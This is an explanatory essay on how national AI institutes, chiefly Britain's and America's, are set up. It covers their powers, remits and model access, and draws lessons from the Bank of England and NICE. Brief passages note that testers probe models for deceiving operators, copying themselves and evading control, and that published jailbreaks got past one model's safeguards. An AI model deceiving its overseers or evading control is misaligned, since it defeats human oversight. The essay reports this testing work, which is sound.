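# How a national AI institute can make trade-offs explicit, learn from error and be honest about its limits

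## What national AI institutes are and what powers they have

A national AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises its government on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced one in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts bodies like the British one in ten other countries. Their official names differ, and some have changed more than once, but their work varies less. Staff obtain a new model, test it, and report the results to ministers, the company that built it and sometimes the public.

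### Frontier models and evaluations

The systems that matter most to these institutes are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build and release them are usually called developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes instead of one. This makes testing difficult, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. Testers therefore have to choose which uses to examine. The frontier also changes as developers release new models, so last year's test results may describe models that have since been replaced.

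An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's founding paper, describes the main kinds. Testers look for abilities that would help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, and for effects on society such as manipulation or discrimination. They try to break the safeguards. They also look for signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers.

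Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes how the US institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The testers measured the model's abilities in biology, in cyber operations and in software and AI development, and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The upgraded model had improved in every area. The testers then tried "jailbreaks", publicly known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and obtained answers that the model should have refused to give. The result was a set of comparisons and a weakness for the developer to fix, with no pass or fail mark. A month later the institute published its pre-release evaluation of another model, OpenAI's o1. OpenAI did not have to wait for the public report and had released o1 thirteen days earlier.

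### Advisers, standards bodies and regulators

An adviser gives its findings to others, who make the decisions. A standards body develops common ways of measuring and building things, which companies may adopt voluntarily or because a law or a customer requires it. A regulator applies binding rules and can act against those who break them.

A standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can do a lot without issuing orders. Since 2017, according to Brookings, developers have voluntarily submitted facial recognition algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and racial background. Buyers can use the rankings to compare products. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does testing that resembles an AI institute's, crashing cars with dummies inside and publishing the data, but it is a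 regulator because it also prescribes national standards for car safety.

The UK institute is an adviser. Its founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for decisions to release a model.

These roles depend on one another. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), a talk by a political philosopher who worked at the US institute in its first year, gives the example of digital watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-generated material. A legislature can easily require watermarks, but nobody can enforce the law until somebody writes the technical standard, which the legislature cannot do itself.

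### The United Kingdom

The British institute began as the AI Safety Institute, which succeeded a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A public body's remit is the written statement of what it must do and what it must leave to others. The institute's remit covered evaluations, safety research, and the voluntary exchange of information with companies and other governments.

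In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after an AI summit in Paris. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament also mentioned partnerships with defence scientists and the national security community. Brookings interpreted the change as a turn away from speculative fears of runaway AI, while Reich considered it little more than rebranding. The current research programme mostly supports Reich's view, since the institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control them and whether they can evade that control. However, its current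 examples of research areas do not include bias and discrimination, which were among its priorities in 2023.

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

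The institute has always been part of a ministry. It was first in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in July 2026. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would take over responsibility for the institute. By October the institute and the Cabinet Office were issuing joint statements, including the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), in which a minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

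The institute's legal powers are small compared with these resources. Developers voluntarily give it pre-release access, meaning permission to test models before the public can use them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this. In autumn 2026, its access to new American models lapsed for 17 days. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified other gaps in the voluntary system. A developer does not have to disclose an incident, or act when the institute's assessment of a model is worse than its own. The committee's list of gaps in British law also includes the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

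Some of this may change. In October 2026, the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The clause would give these powers to the government rather than specifically to the institute. It would also be difficult to enforce, because American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models.

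### The United States

The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The latest change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. NASA is revising its vocabulary to comply with that order, according to a notice on Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024).

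The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which set it up under NIST's leadership. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary too, and Reich thought companies had good reasons to want them. A developer whose model the government has tested can say that it does not rely only on its own checks, and may be in a better position if someone later sues.

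The US centre has had little money and unstable leadership. Reich recalled that Congress never authorised or funded the original institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of what he called "couch change" in its budget. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned. The head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

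Its place in the Commerce Department is not entirely settled. Former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had recently begun taking informal direction from the White House as well, and Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Governments in both countries have renamed and reorganized their institutes at short notice, which would be harder to do if the institutes had their own statutes.

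### Other countries and the European Union

Australia's institute is an adviser that works through existing regulators. According to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, it monitors and tests AI systems and shares what it learns, while each regulator keeps its powers over its own field. Cavanaugh and Camilleri class Japan's institute with Britain's. Canada and Japan were among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Germany is debating what legal form such a body should take. The European Union's AI Office differs from all of these because its work rests on binding law, and Reich used it as his example of government's coercive power over AI.

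### Three design tasks

Whatever its legal form, an institute has to be designed to state its trade-offs openly, correct its rules and judgements as evidence arrives, and tell the public what it can and cannot achieve.

A trade-off is a choice in which more of one valued thing means less of another. An institute should not make the largest trade-offs in this field. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's view is that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide how much risk a society accepts in return for the benefits of AI. But even an institute that only advises makes many smaller choices, such as which dangers to test for, how long to spend on each model and how much to publish.

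An institute that does not make such choices explicit cannot later tell whether it chose well. Suppose a developer gives the staff ten days with a new model, and they spend all ten testing its ability to help with cyberattacks and none on biology. A year later, someone uses the model in an attempt to make a pathogen. If the staff recorded their choice and the reasons for it, they can see that they misjudged where the danger lay and divide their time differently for the next model. Without a record, they will struggle to tell whether they chose the wrong tests, ran a poor test or had bad luck, and they will not know what to correct.

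If people believe an institute's tests prove a model safe, the institute will struggle to admit error, because every failure will look like a broken promise. This can happen even if the institute never makes that claim. Reich worried that the US institute would come to be seen as a "safety certification agency" because developers gained from having its name attached to their models. He and his colleagues kept repeating that they ran a narrow range of tests on specific risks. The British government had taken the same precaution in 2023, when it acknowledged in its institute's founding paper that evaluations might not reveal all of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards work.

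Honesty about limits depends on making trade-offs explicit and learning from error. Some of an institute's limits come from the law, such as having no power to demand a model, and some come from the state of the science. Others come from its own choices about what to leave untested, which it can report accurately only if it recorded them. Its account of these limits also goes out of date as models and tests change, so someone has to revise it.

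In a letter sent to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, the UK institute wrote that it believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Because the institute stated its uncertainty along with its judgement, it can change its mind later without contradicting itself. But the passages Burnham read out did not include what evidence would change its mind, which makes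 it harder for Parliament to know when to ask again.

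## Trade-offs built into an institute's design

Governments make several trade-offs when they set up an AI institute. They make some deliberately and others by default, because one option is quicker or cheaper to arrange.

### Voluntary access or independence from developers

An institute that relies on voluntary access can see models early and talk frankly with the engineers who built them, but it has no assurance that the access will continue. The British institute chose voluntary access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. According to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, the institute was also the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with new hacking abilities. *Deutsches AI Security Institut* (2026), a position paper from the German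 digital industry association Bitkom, attributes this success to the quality of the institute's research. Bitkom believes developers share unreleased models because they benefit from the testers' expertise.

That expertise did not protect the institute in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior American official said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, that the US went first "because they're American companies", and that this was already the policy for every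 new frontier model. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

The companies did not object. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, announcing that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have Mythos 5.1.

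On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international safety work, but gave no official explanation. The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was probably longer because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

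The episode revealed that the institute depended on the goodwill of developers who themselves needed the goodwill of their own government, a dependence the voluntary system had hidden. American officials also reportedly approve which companies get early access to some Anthropic and OpenAI models, although The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* notes that the White House calls participation "voluntary".

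Legal powers would make an institute less dependent on developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. But a developer has reason to be guarded with an organisation that can fine it. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, see this problem in Germany, where the new institute began as a "virtual" body drawing on staff at two existing authorities, the cybersecurity authority and the Federal Network Agency, which helps to enforce the AI Act. A developer that shares information voluntarily might fear that the agency would use it to ask the Commission to take action. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should pass only general findings to the two authorities and keep confidential information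 about individual developers to itself.

A British power to demand models would not have solved the problem of September 2026, because American companies would have faced one government demanding a model and another asking them to withhold it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute rely less on early access by doing more work that does not need it, such as research on how to verify what AI agents have done. That would make another interruption less damaging, but ministers could not learn from such work what next month's model can do.

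### A broad remit or a narrow one

A narrow remit lets an institute build deep expertise in a few kinds of harm, but it may miss others, including unexpected ones, that a broad remit would let it look for.

The British institute narrowed its remit when it changed its name in February 2025. The government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed it, argued that the change would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them and would support economic growth. He also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping two subjects.

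The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the removal of bias from the national institute's remit. It was concerned that a system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan can harm people by treating them unfairly, even when no attacker is involved. An institute that looks only for security threats would not look for this kind of harm.

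Bitkom wants Germany's institute to have a narrow remit, studying cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and leaving labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies already responsible for them. It argues that a limited mission would also help the institute resist political capture and preserve its technical reputation. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, many of which those other bodies regulate, so it has an interest in keeping a well-funded new institute out of those areas. Its argument is still reasonable where another body has the staff and model access to do the work, but a narrow remit leaves harms unexamined where no such body exists.

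Germany has not settled the question. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish the institute, apparently with cybersecurity mainly in mind. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase covering a wider range of subjects. Pralle and colleagues warn that this uncertainty is a problem because developers deciding whether to share a model want to know whether the scientists they are dealing with may later become regulators.

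The remit also has to specify which models it covers. Pralle and colleagues would include some that are specialised rather than general-purpose, such as models trained on genomes, which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also caution that defining frontier AI too broadly would overextend the staff.

The American centre also has a narrow remit. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, it told staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording favours work on dangers that can already be shown over work on those that are still hypothetical.

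### Published methods or secret ones

Publishing a test lets other scientists check it, repeat it and find its mistakes. It also tells developers what to prepare for.

Car safety shows how this can happen without anyone cheating. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and the ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did equally well. Several manufacturers had improved the side they knew the institute would test.

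An AI developer could do something similar by training a model on published test questions or similar ones. The model's score would then overstate how safely it behaves elsewhere. Some tests are also dangerous to publish. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, experts have to write difficult questions and correct answers, and a complete set would help an attacker.

Keeping tests secret also has disadvantages. Outsiders cannot tell whether a test is any good, and a developer that disputes a result has little to examine. Other countries' institutes may spend months building a test that already exists. Secrecy also makes it harder to produce the reproducible results that Bitkom wants as a basis for the German government's decisions.

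In 2024 the British institute announced that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, but that year it also released Inspect, the software on which it runs evaluations, for anyone to use. Outsiders can therefore examine how the software runs and scores a test without seeing the most sensitive questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes have adopted Inspect, and they think it could become an industry standard and lower costs for new testing firms.

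NIST similarly publishes the procedure and error rates for its facial recognition tests but uses photographs that the developers never see. This seems the best available compromise for AI too, although it works less well when the test method itself is sensitive, such as a new way of getting past a model's safeguards. An institute could also let a few outside experts with security clearance inspect its secret tests, and publish old tests once they are neither useful nor dangerous.

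### Fast results before release or thorough ones after it

A warning is most useful before release, because the developer can still fix or delay the model. But testers usually have little time then, and the version they examine may differ from the one the public receives. After release, they can repeat their experiments and study how people use the system. By then some harm may have happened, and if the developer has let people download the model, nobody can take back all the copies.

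Medicines regulation offers some evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of a review. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Companies were more likely to withdraw the deadline drugs for safety reasons, and those drugs were more likely to need a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the analysis, and drugs that reach the deadline may simply be harder to judge. Still, the finding is a reason to take care when a developer's launch date determines how long testers have.

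The British and American institutes have put most of their effort into testing models before release. In May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the security implications of new models before they reached the market.

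Two governments that want to test the same model before release also compete for time. If the developer has fixed its launch date and the American review comes first, each day of that review leaves the British one day fewer for theirs. The access the British institute regained in October is therefore more useful if it can test alongside the Americans than if it has to wait for them.

An institute can do both kinds of work in two rounds. A short test before release could concentrate on dangers that nobody could reverse afterwards, such as help with biological weapons, and a second round could cover the slower questions. The second round would need staff and money just as the next model arrives. The German proposals lean towards slower work, as they would have the institute produce regular assessments of frontier AI for several ministries in addition to its technical tests.

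### Closeness to ministers or distance from them

The British institute is a unit inside a ministry, which gives it easy access to the people who make decisions. Its November letter went straight to the Prime Minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which the Prime Minister will chair, and gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards. The institute's senior staff also have roles in government. When Jade Leung became its vice-chair in September, she also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

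The disadvantage of placing an institute inside a ministry is that it is exposed to whatever happens to the ministry. Burnham dissolved the AI Security Institute's first ministry, which was three and a half years old, the day after he took office. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described the result as scattering technology policy across government. Setting up a new or medium-sized department costs about £15 million at the start and considerably more in lost productivity, according to Institute for Government figures in Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). An earlier merged business department took two years to work normally. The institute kept testing models through the change, so the damage to its work may have been small. On 30 November, its web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell,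 2026) still placed it in the dissolved department.

A minister can also influence what an institute studies and how it describes its findings. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* argues that scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. It recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. The American centre's informal reporting line to the White House raises the same concern.

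Germany is considering a limited liability company (*GmbH*) with the federal government as its only shareholder. The model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has this form and its own law. The German centre Kira, which studies AI risks, recommends the same arrangement for an independent scientific institute in *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register.

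The main attraction is freedom over pay. German budget rules normally prevent a body that depends on federal money from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees. The SPRIND law lets SPRIND grant its own exceptions for compelling reasons, so it can make offers to candidates quickly. The law also lets it carry 30 per cent of its yearly federal allocation into the next year or move it between approved purposes. An AI institute could use this flexibility when a new model changes its research priorities within weeks. Bitkom proposes giving the institute at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, but releasing the money only as the institute hires top specialists.

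The GmbH form mostly distances an institute from civil service rules, though supporters sometimes describe it as independent. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues, who favour the company, acknowledge that its advantages would come from the special law and the articles of association rather than from the legal form. They leave open whether a public authority could get the same freedoms. If it could, the case for a company would be much weaker. In July 2026 the German government said it could not yet give details of the permanent structure.

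France linked four existing organisations instead of creating a new legal entity. This is quick and uses expertise that the state already has, but the institute's work then depends on four sets of managers with other duties. A group of German researchers had a related worry about fragmentation when they drew up a concept for a national institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, warned against simply building another centre.

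A statutory body has more protection because ministers cannot abolish it or rewrite its duties without going back to parliament. Britain used this form in 2011 for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which prepares the government's economic forecasts. The law gives the office complete discretion in how it performs its duties and a right to the government information it needs. A statutory body is slower to set up and change, because passing and amending laws takes time. A statute that listed today's AI risks in detail would soon be out of date, so the law would have to protect the institute's independence and leave the list of tests to the staff. South Korea's AI Basic Act provides a legal basis for its institute, but the British and American institutes have no such law.

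A privately endowed institute would be the most distant from ministers. It would live on the investment income from a donor's gift, which no government could cut. To match the British institute's £66 million a year while spending 4 per cent of the fund annually, it would need about £1.65 billion. Few donors could afford this, and some of those most interested in AI made their fortunes from it, so the institute would avoid depending on ministers but face suspicion about its donor. It would also find it harder to see classified intelligence, and developers would gain less from its attention than from a government's. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a more modest version. The Nuffield Foundation, an endowed charity, set it up in 2018, and it could criticise the government's change to the British institute's remit without risking its main source of money. Such a body is probably more useful as a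 critic of a national institute than as a replacement for one.

### Promoting an industry while judging its safety

Having one organisation both promote an industry and oversee its safety has practical advantages, because the people who help the industry grow understand its technology and companies talk to them willingly. But bad news about safety can then hurt the organisation's efforts to promote the industry.

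The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known case. A 1954 law required it both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from their hazards. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from its reactor development staff, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the arrangement lost public confidence.

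In the mid-1960s the commission updated its estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could do. Reactors had become larger, and the results were much worse than in 1957. The commission did not publish them until 1973. A second dispute concerned the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor core with water. In small-scale experiments in Idaho, the water did not reach the core the way designers had expected. The commission issued interim rules and held public hearings that began in 1972 and lasted more than a year. Engineers from its own laboratories testified to their doubts. Regulators depended for evidence on the division that developed new reactors, because it controlled much of the money for safety research.

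Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own research office, and the development of nuclear power to a separate energy agency. Congress acted partly for safety and partly because the oil crisis had made it want a stronger energy programme. Attitudes did not change at once, because many of the same people moved to the new regulator. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived at the regulator.

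Several AI institutes have a version of the Atomic Energy Commission's double role of promoting a technology and overseeing its safety, though they have much less power than the Commission, which could license reactors. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department described its renamed centre as "pro-innovation" and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same staff are also supposed to report weaknesses in American models. The German institute is to assess both the opportunities and the risks of advanced AI. This is a milder conflict, because studying a benefit does not require promoting it.

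Britain's institute has no formal duty to promote the industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would give it a larger part in building up British firms that test AI systems for customers, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would help set the requirements for sensitive uses, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms. Keeping certification elsewhere is sensible, but staff who had spent years helping a firm grow might still hesitate to criticise its tests. A government that wanted both a larger testing industry and frank criticism of its work would do better to give the business support to another body, which could draw on the institute's technical advice.

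The table shows the positions of three institutes at the start of December 2026.

| Choice | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access or independence | Voluntary access, restored in October 2026; the government has proposed legal powers for itself | Voluntary agreements with developers; the White House has sought first review | No regulatory powers; relies on developers' cooperation |
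| Broad or narrow remit | Narrowed to security in 2025 | Narrow, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Began with security; a wider second phase is planned |
| Published or secret methods | Software open, details of tests confidential | Has stopped publishing its research | Not yet settled |
| Before or after release | Mainly before | Mainly before | Proposals combine model tests with regular assessments for ministries |
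| Closeness to ministers | Unit in the Cabinet Office | Part of the Commerce Department | Virtual body at two authorities; permanent legal form undecided |
| Promotion and safety | No formal duty to promote the industry | Tests models and defends American industry against foreign rules | Assesses opportunities as well as risks |

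## Recording trade-offs so that they can be challenged

Some public bodies have made difficult trade-offs in the open for decades, and an AI institute could borrow from several of their methods. These methods differ in who sets the aim, who decides, what the public can read afterwards and who can object.

### The Bank of England's remit and open letters

When a war makes oil scarce, prices rise and the economy slows. The Bank of England can bring inflation down faster by raising interest rates, but for a time companies produce less and some people lose their jobs.

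In 1998 Parliament gave the Bank of England the aim of keeping prices stable and, subject to that, supporting the government's economic policy. The Treasury must define stable prices at least once a year, and does so in a published remit letter. The Chancellor, John Healey, sent the latest one on 28 October 2026, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026). He kept the target at 2 per cent inflation a year, and a miss below the target counts as much as a miss above it.

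A Monetary Policy Committee of nine people then sets the interest rate. Five are senior Bank staff, and the Chancellor appoints the other four from outside. A Treasury representative attends the meetings but cannot vote. The Bank publishes the minutes and the votes, so outsiders can see how close a decision was. The Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) recorded a 5–4 vote to keep the rate at 3.75 per cent, with the minority wanting a cut. The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) recorded an 8–1 vote to raise the rate to 4 per cent, with the dissenter wanting 4.25. Members also explain their votes to MPs in writing. Megan Greene (2026), for example, wrote that she had voted for a cut in May 2025 but then voted to hold because she thought further cuts might let inflation persist.

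If inflation moves more than one percentage point from the target in either direction, the governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* lists what the letter should contain:

- why inflation missed the target, and where it is likely to go next
- what the committee is doing about it
- how long the committee thinks the return to target should take
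- what trade-off it made between inflation and output
- how this meets the government's objectives.

The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the next meeting, which gives the committee time to decide on a strategy. If inflation is still more than a percentage point off target three months later, the governor has to write again. The Chancellor replies in public and can comment on whether the committee struck the right balance.

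Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, write this balance as a formula. In each period the committee suffers a loss of

(inflation − target)² + λ × (output − potential output)²

and it tries to keep the total loss, over the present and all future periods, as small as possible. Later periods count for less. Potential output is roughly what the economy can produce without adding to inflation, and λ (lambda) is the weight on output. If λ is 0.25, output 2 per cent below potential is as bad as inflation one point off target. If λ is zero, only inflation matters.

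The Treasury sets the committee's target but leaves it to choose λ, the weight on output. Harrison and Waldron call this remit an "incomplete contract". The governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), defended the arrangement in *Remaining anchored*, arguing that the right weight depends on what has gone wrong. He would give output a high weight against the direct effect of higher fuel prices, because raising interest rates cannot prevent it, and a moderate weight as companies pass on their costs. He would give output a low weight if workers and companies started to raise wages and prices because they expected more inflation.

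The open letters are less clear than this. In April 2026, after inflation had reached 3.3 per cent, Bailey (2026) wrote to Rachel Reeves, then the Chancellor. He explained the causes in detail, including the rise in petrol prices from 130 to about 157 pence a litre. He was vague about the trade-off, writing that inflation would return to target "in the medium term" without giving a date or estimating how much output the committee was prepared to lose. Reeves replied the same day, as HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026) shows, and Healey did the same when the next letter came in September. Such quick replies suggest a prepared exchange rather than a close examination. A required list of topics makes a thin answer obvious, but somebody still has to press for a better one.

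Inflation has averaged 2.5 per cent since 1997, compared with 7.3 per cent over the previous thirty years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), though it has been above target for most of the past five years. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the improvement is due to the letters rather than to the Bank's independence or calmer world markets. The Bank told the same committee that both the yearly remit and the open letter are unusual, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Many other countries review their remits perhaps every five years.

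The Bank also recalled a 1998 estimate by the economist Charlie Bean that inflation would be more than a point off target, the trigger for a letter, 40 to 60 per cent of the time. But no governor had to write one until 2007, ten years after the system began. Whoever designs a similar trigger for an AI institute should expect to misjudge how often it will go off and plan to adjust it.

### NICE and the cost of a year of health

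The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines are good value for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. When NICE recommends one, the NHS normally has to make funding available within three months. Since the budget is limited, the money has to come from other care.

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, or two years at half of full health. The weights for different states of health come from surveys in which thousands of members of the public judge how good or bad each state would be.

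Suppose patients on the current treatment live for one year at 40 per cent of full health, which is 0.4 QALYs. On a new medicine they live for three years at 80 per cent, which is 2.4 QALYs. The medicine adds 2 QALYs, so if it costs £60,000 more than the current treatment, the NHS pays £30,000 for each QALY gained.

NICE compares that figure with a threshold. It had no explicit threshold when it opened in 1999. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which reflected its committees' past decisions, according to DHSC's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). An AI institute could likewise decide its early cases one by one, then work out what those decisions implied and publish the result, provided it kept records of them.

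An independent committee applies the threshold to each medicine with some discretion. It hears from patients, carers and doctors, and can accept a higher price for severe diseases. For very rare diseases NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000. NICE publishes draft recommendations for comment, then final guidance with its reasons. The company and the patient and professional groups involved can appeal to a panel that took no part in the decision. They must show that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that was unreasonable given the evidence. If they win, the case usually goes back to the committee, because the panel does not decide whether the NHS should buy the medicine.

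In December 2025 the government announced that the standard range would rise to £25,000–£35,000, and NICE now applies it. NICE (2025) was recommending 91 per cent of the medicines it assessed, about 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five more. The government wanted to make Britain more attractive to drug companies, and the rise accompanied a deal with the United States on medicine prices. The government did not argue that a QALY had become more valuable to patients or that the NHS had become less efficient at producing them. The department thought the threshold should also reflect aims outside health economics.

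Health economists have a different idea of what the threshold should measure. Vallejo‑Torres and others describe it as an estimate of the health that the system produces with its last pound, which is what patients elsewhere lose when money moves to a new medicine. In *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold*, Claxton and colleagues (2015) compared the health results of local areas that had spent different amounts, and estimated that the NHS gained one QALY for every £12,936. The department later rounded this up to £15,000 to allow for uncertainty and price rises, according to *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, by the ABPI, the drug industry's association.

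If Claxton and colleagues are right, a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY takes about 2.3 QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. Those patients do not know who they are, because the loss comes as a longer wait or a missed appointment somewhere in the system. The industry accepted in ABPI's *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* that such losses occur, but complained that critics overlook the wider economic benefits. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in its guide to appraising public spending. Each of these numbers is defensible as an answer to a different question, and because they are public, people can argue about which question NICE should ask.

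The explicit number also gave interested parties something definite to bargain over. The industry campaigned to raise it, and it became part of a trade negotiation. The same might have happened with a vaguer standard, but outsiders would have found it harder to see what had changed or work out the cost.

Until March 2026 only NICE's board could change the threshold. Ministers then took the power to set it themselves, although they still cannot tell NICE what to recommend on an individual medicine. DHSC (2025) also proposed that NICE need not consult on procedural changes that follow from a minister's instruction. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* reported that 76 per cent of respondents to the consultation opposed this, but the department went ahead. Pye's (2026) *Campaigners threaten legal action over move that 'ends' NICE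 independence* reported that two campaign groups threatened in May to take the government to court. Voters can now see which minister is responsible for the threshold, which is an improvement on a board few of them could name. But people outside government have lost a chance to object before a change takes effect.

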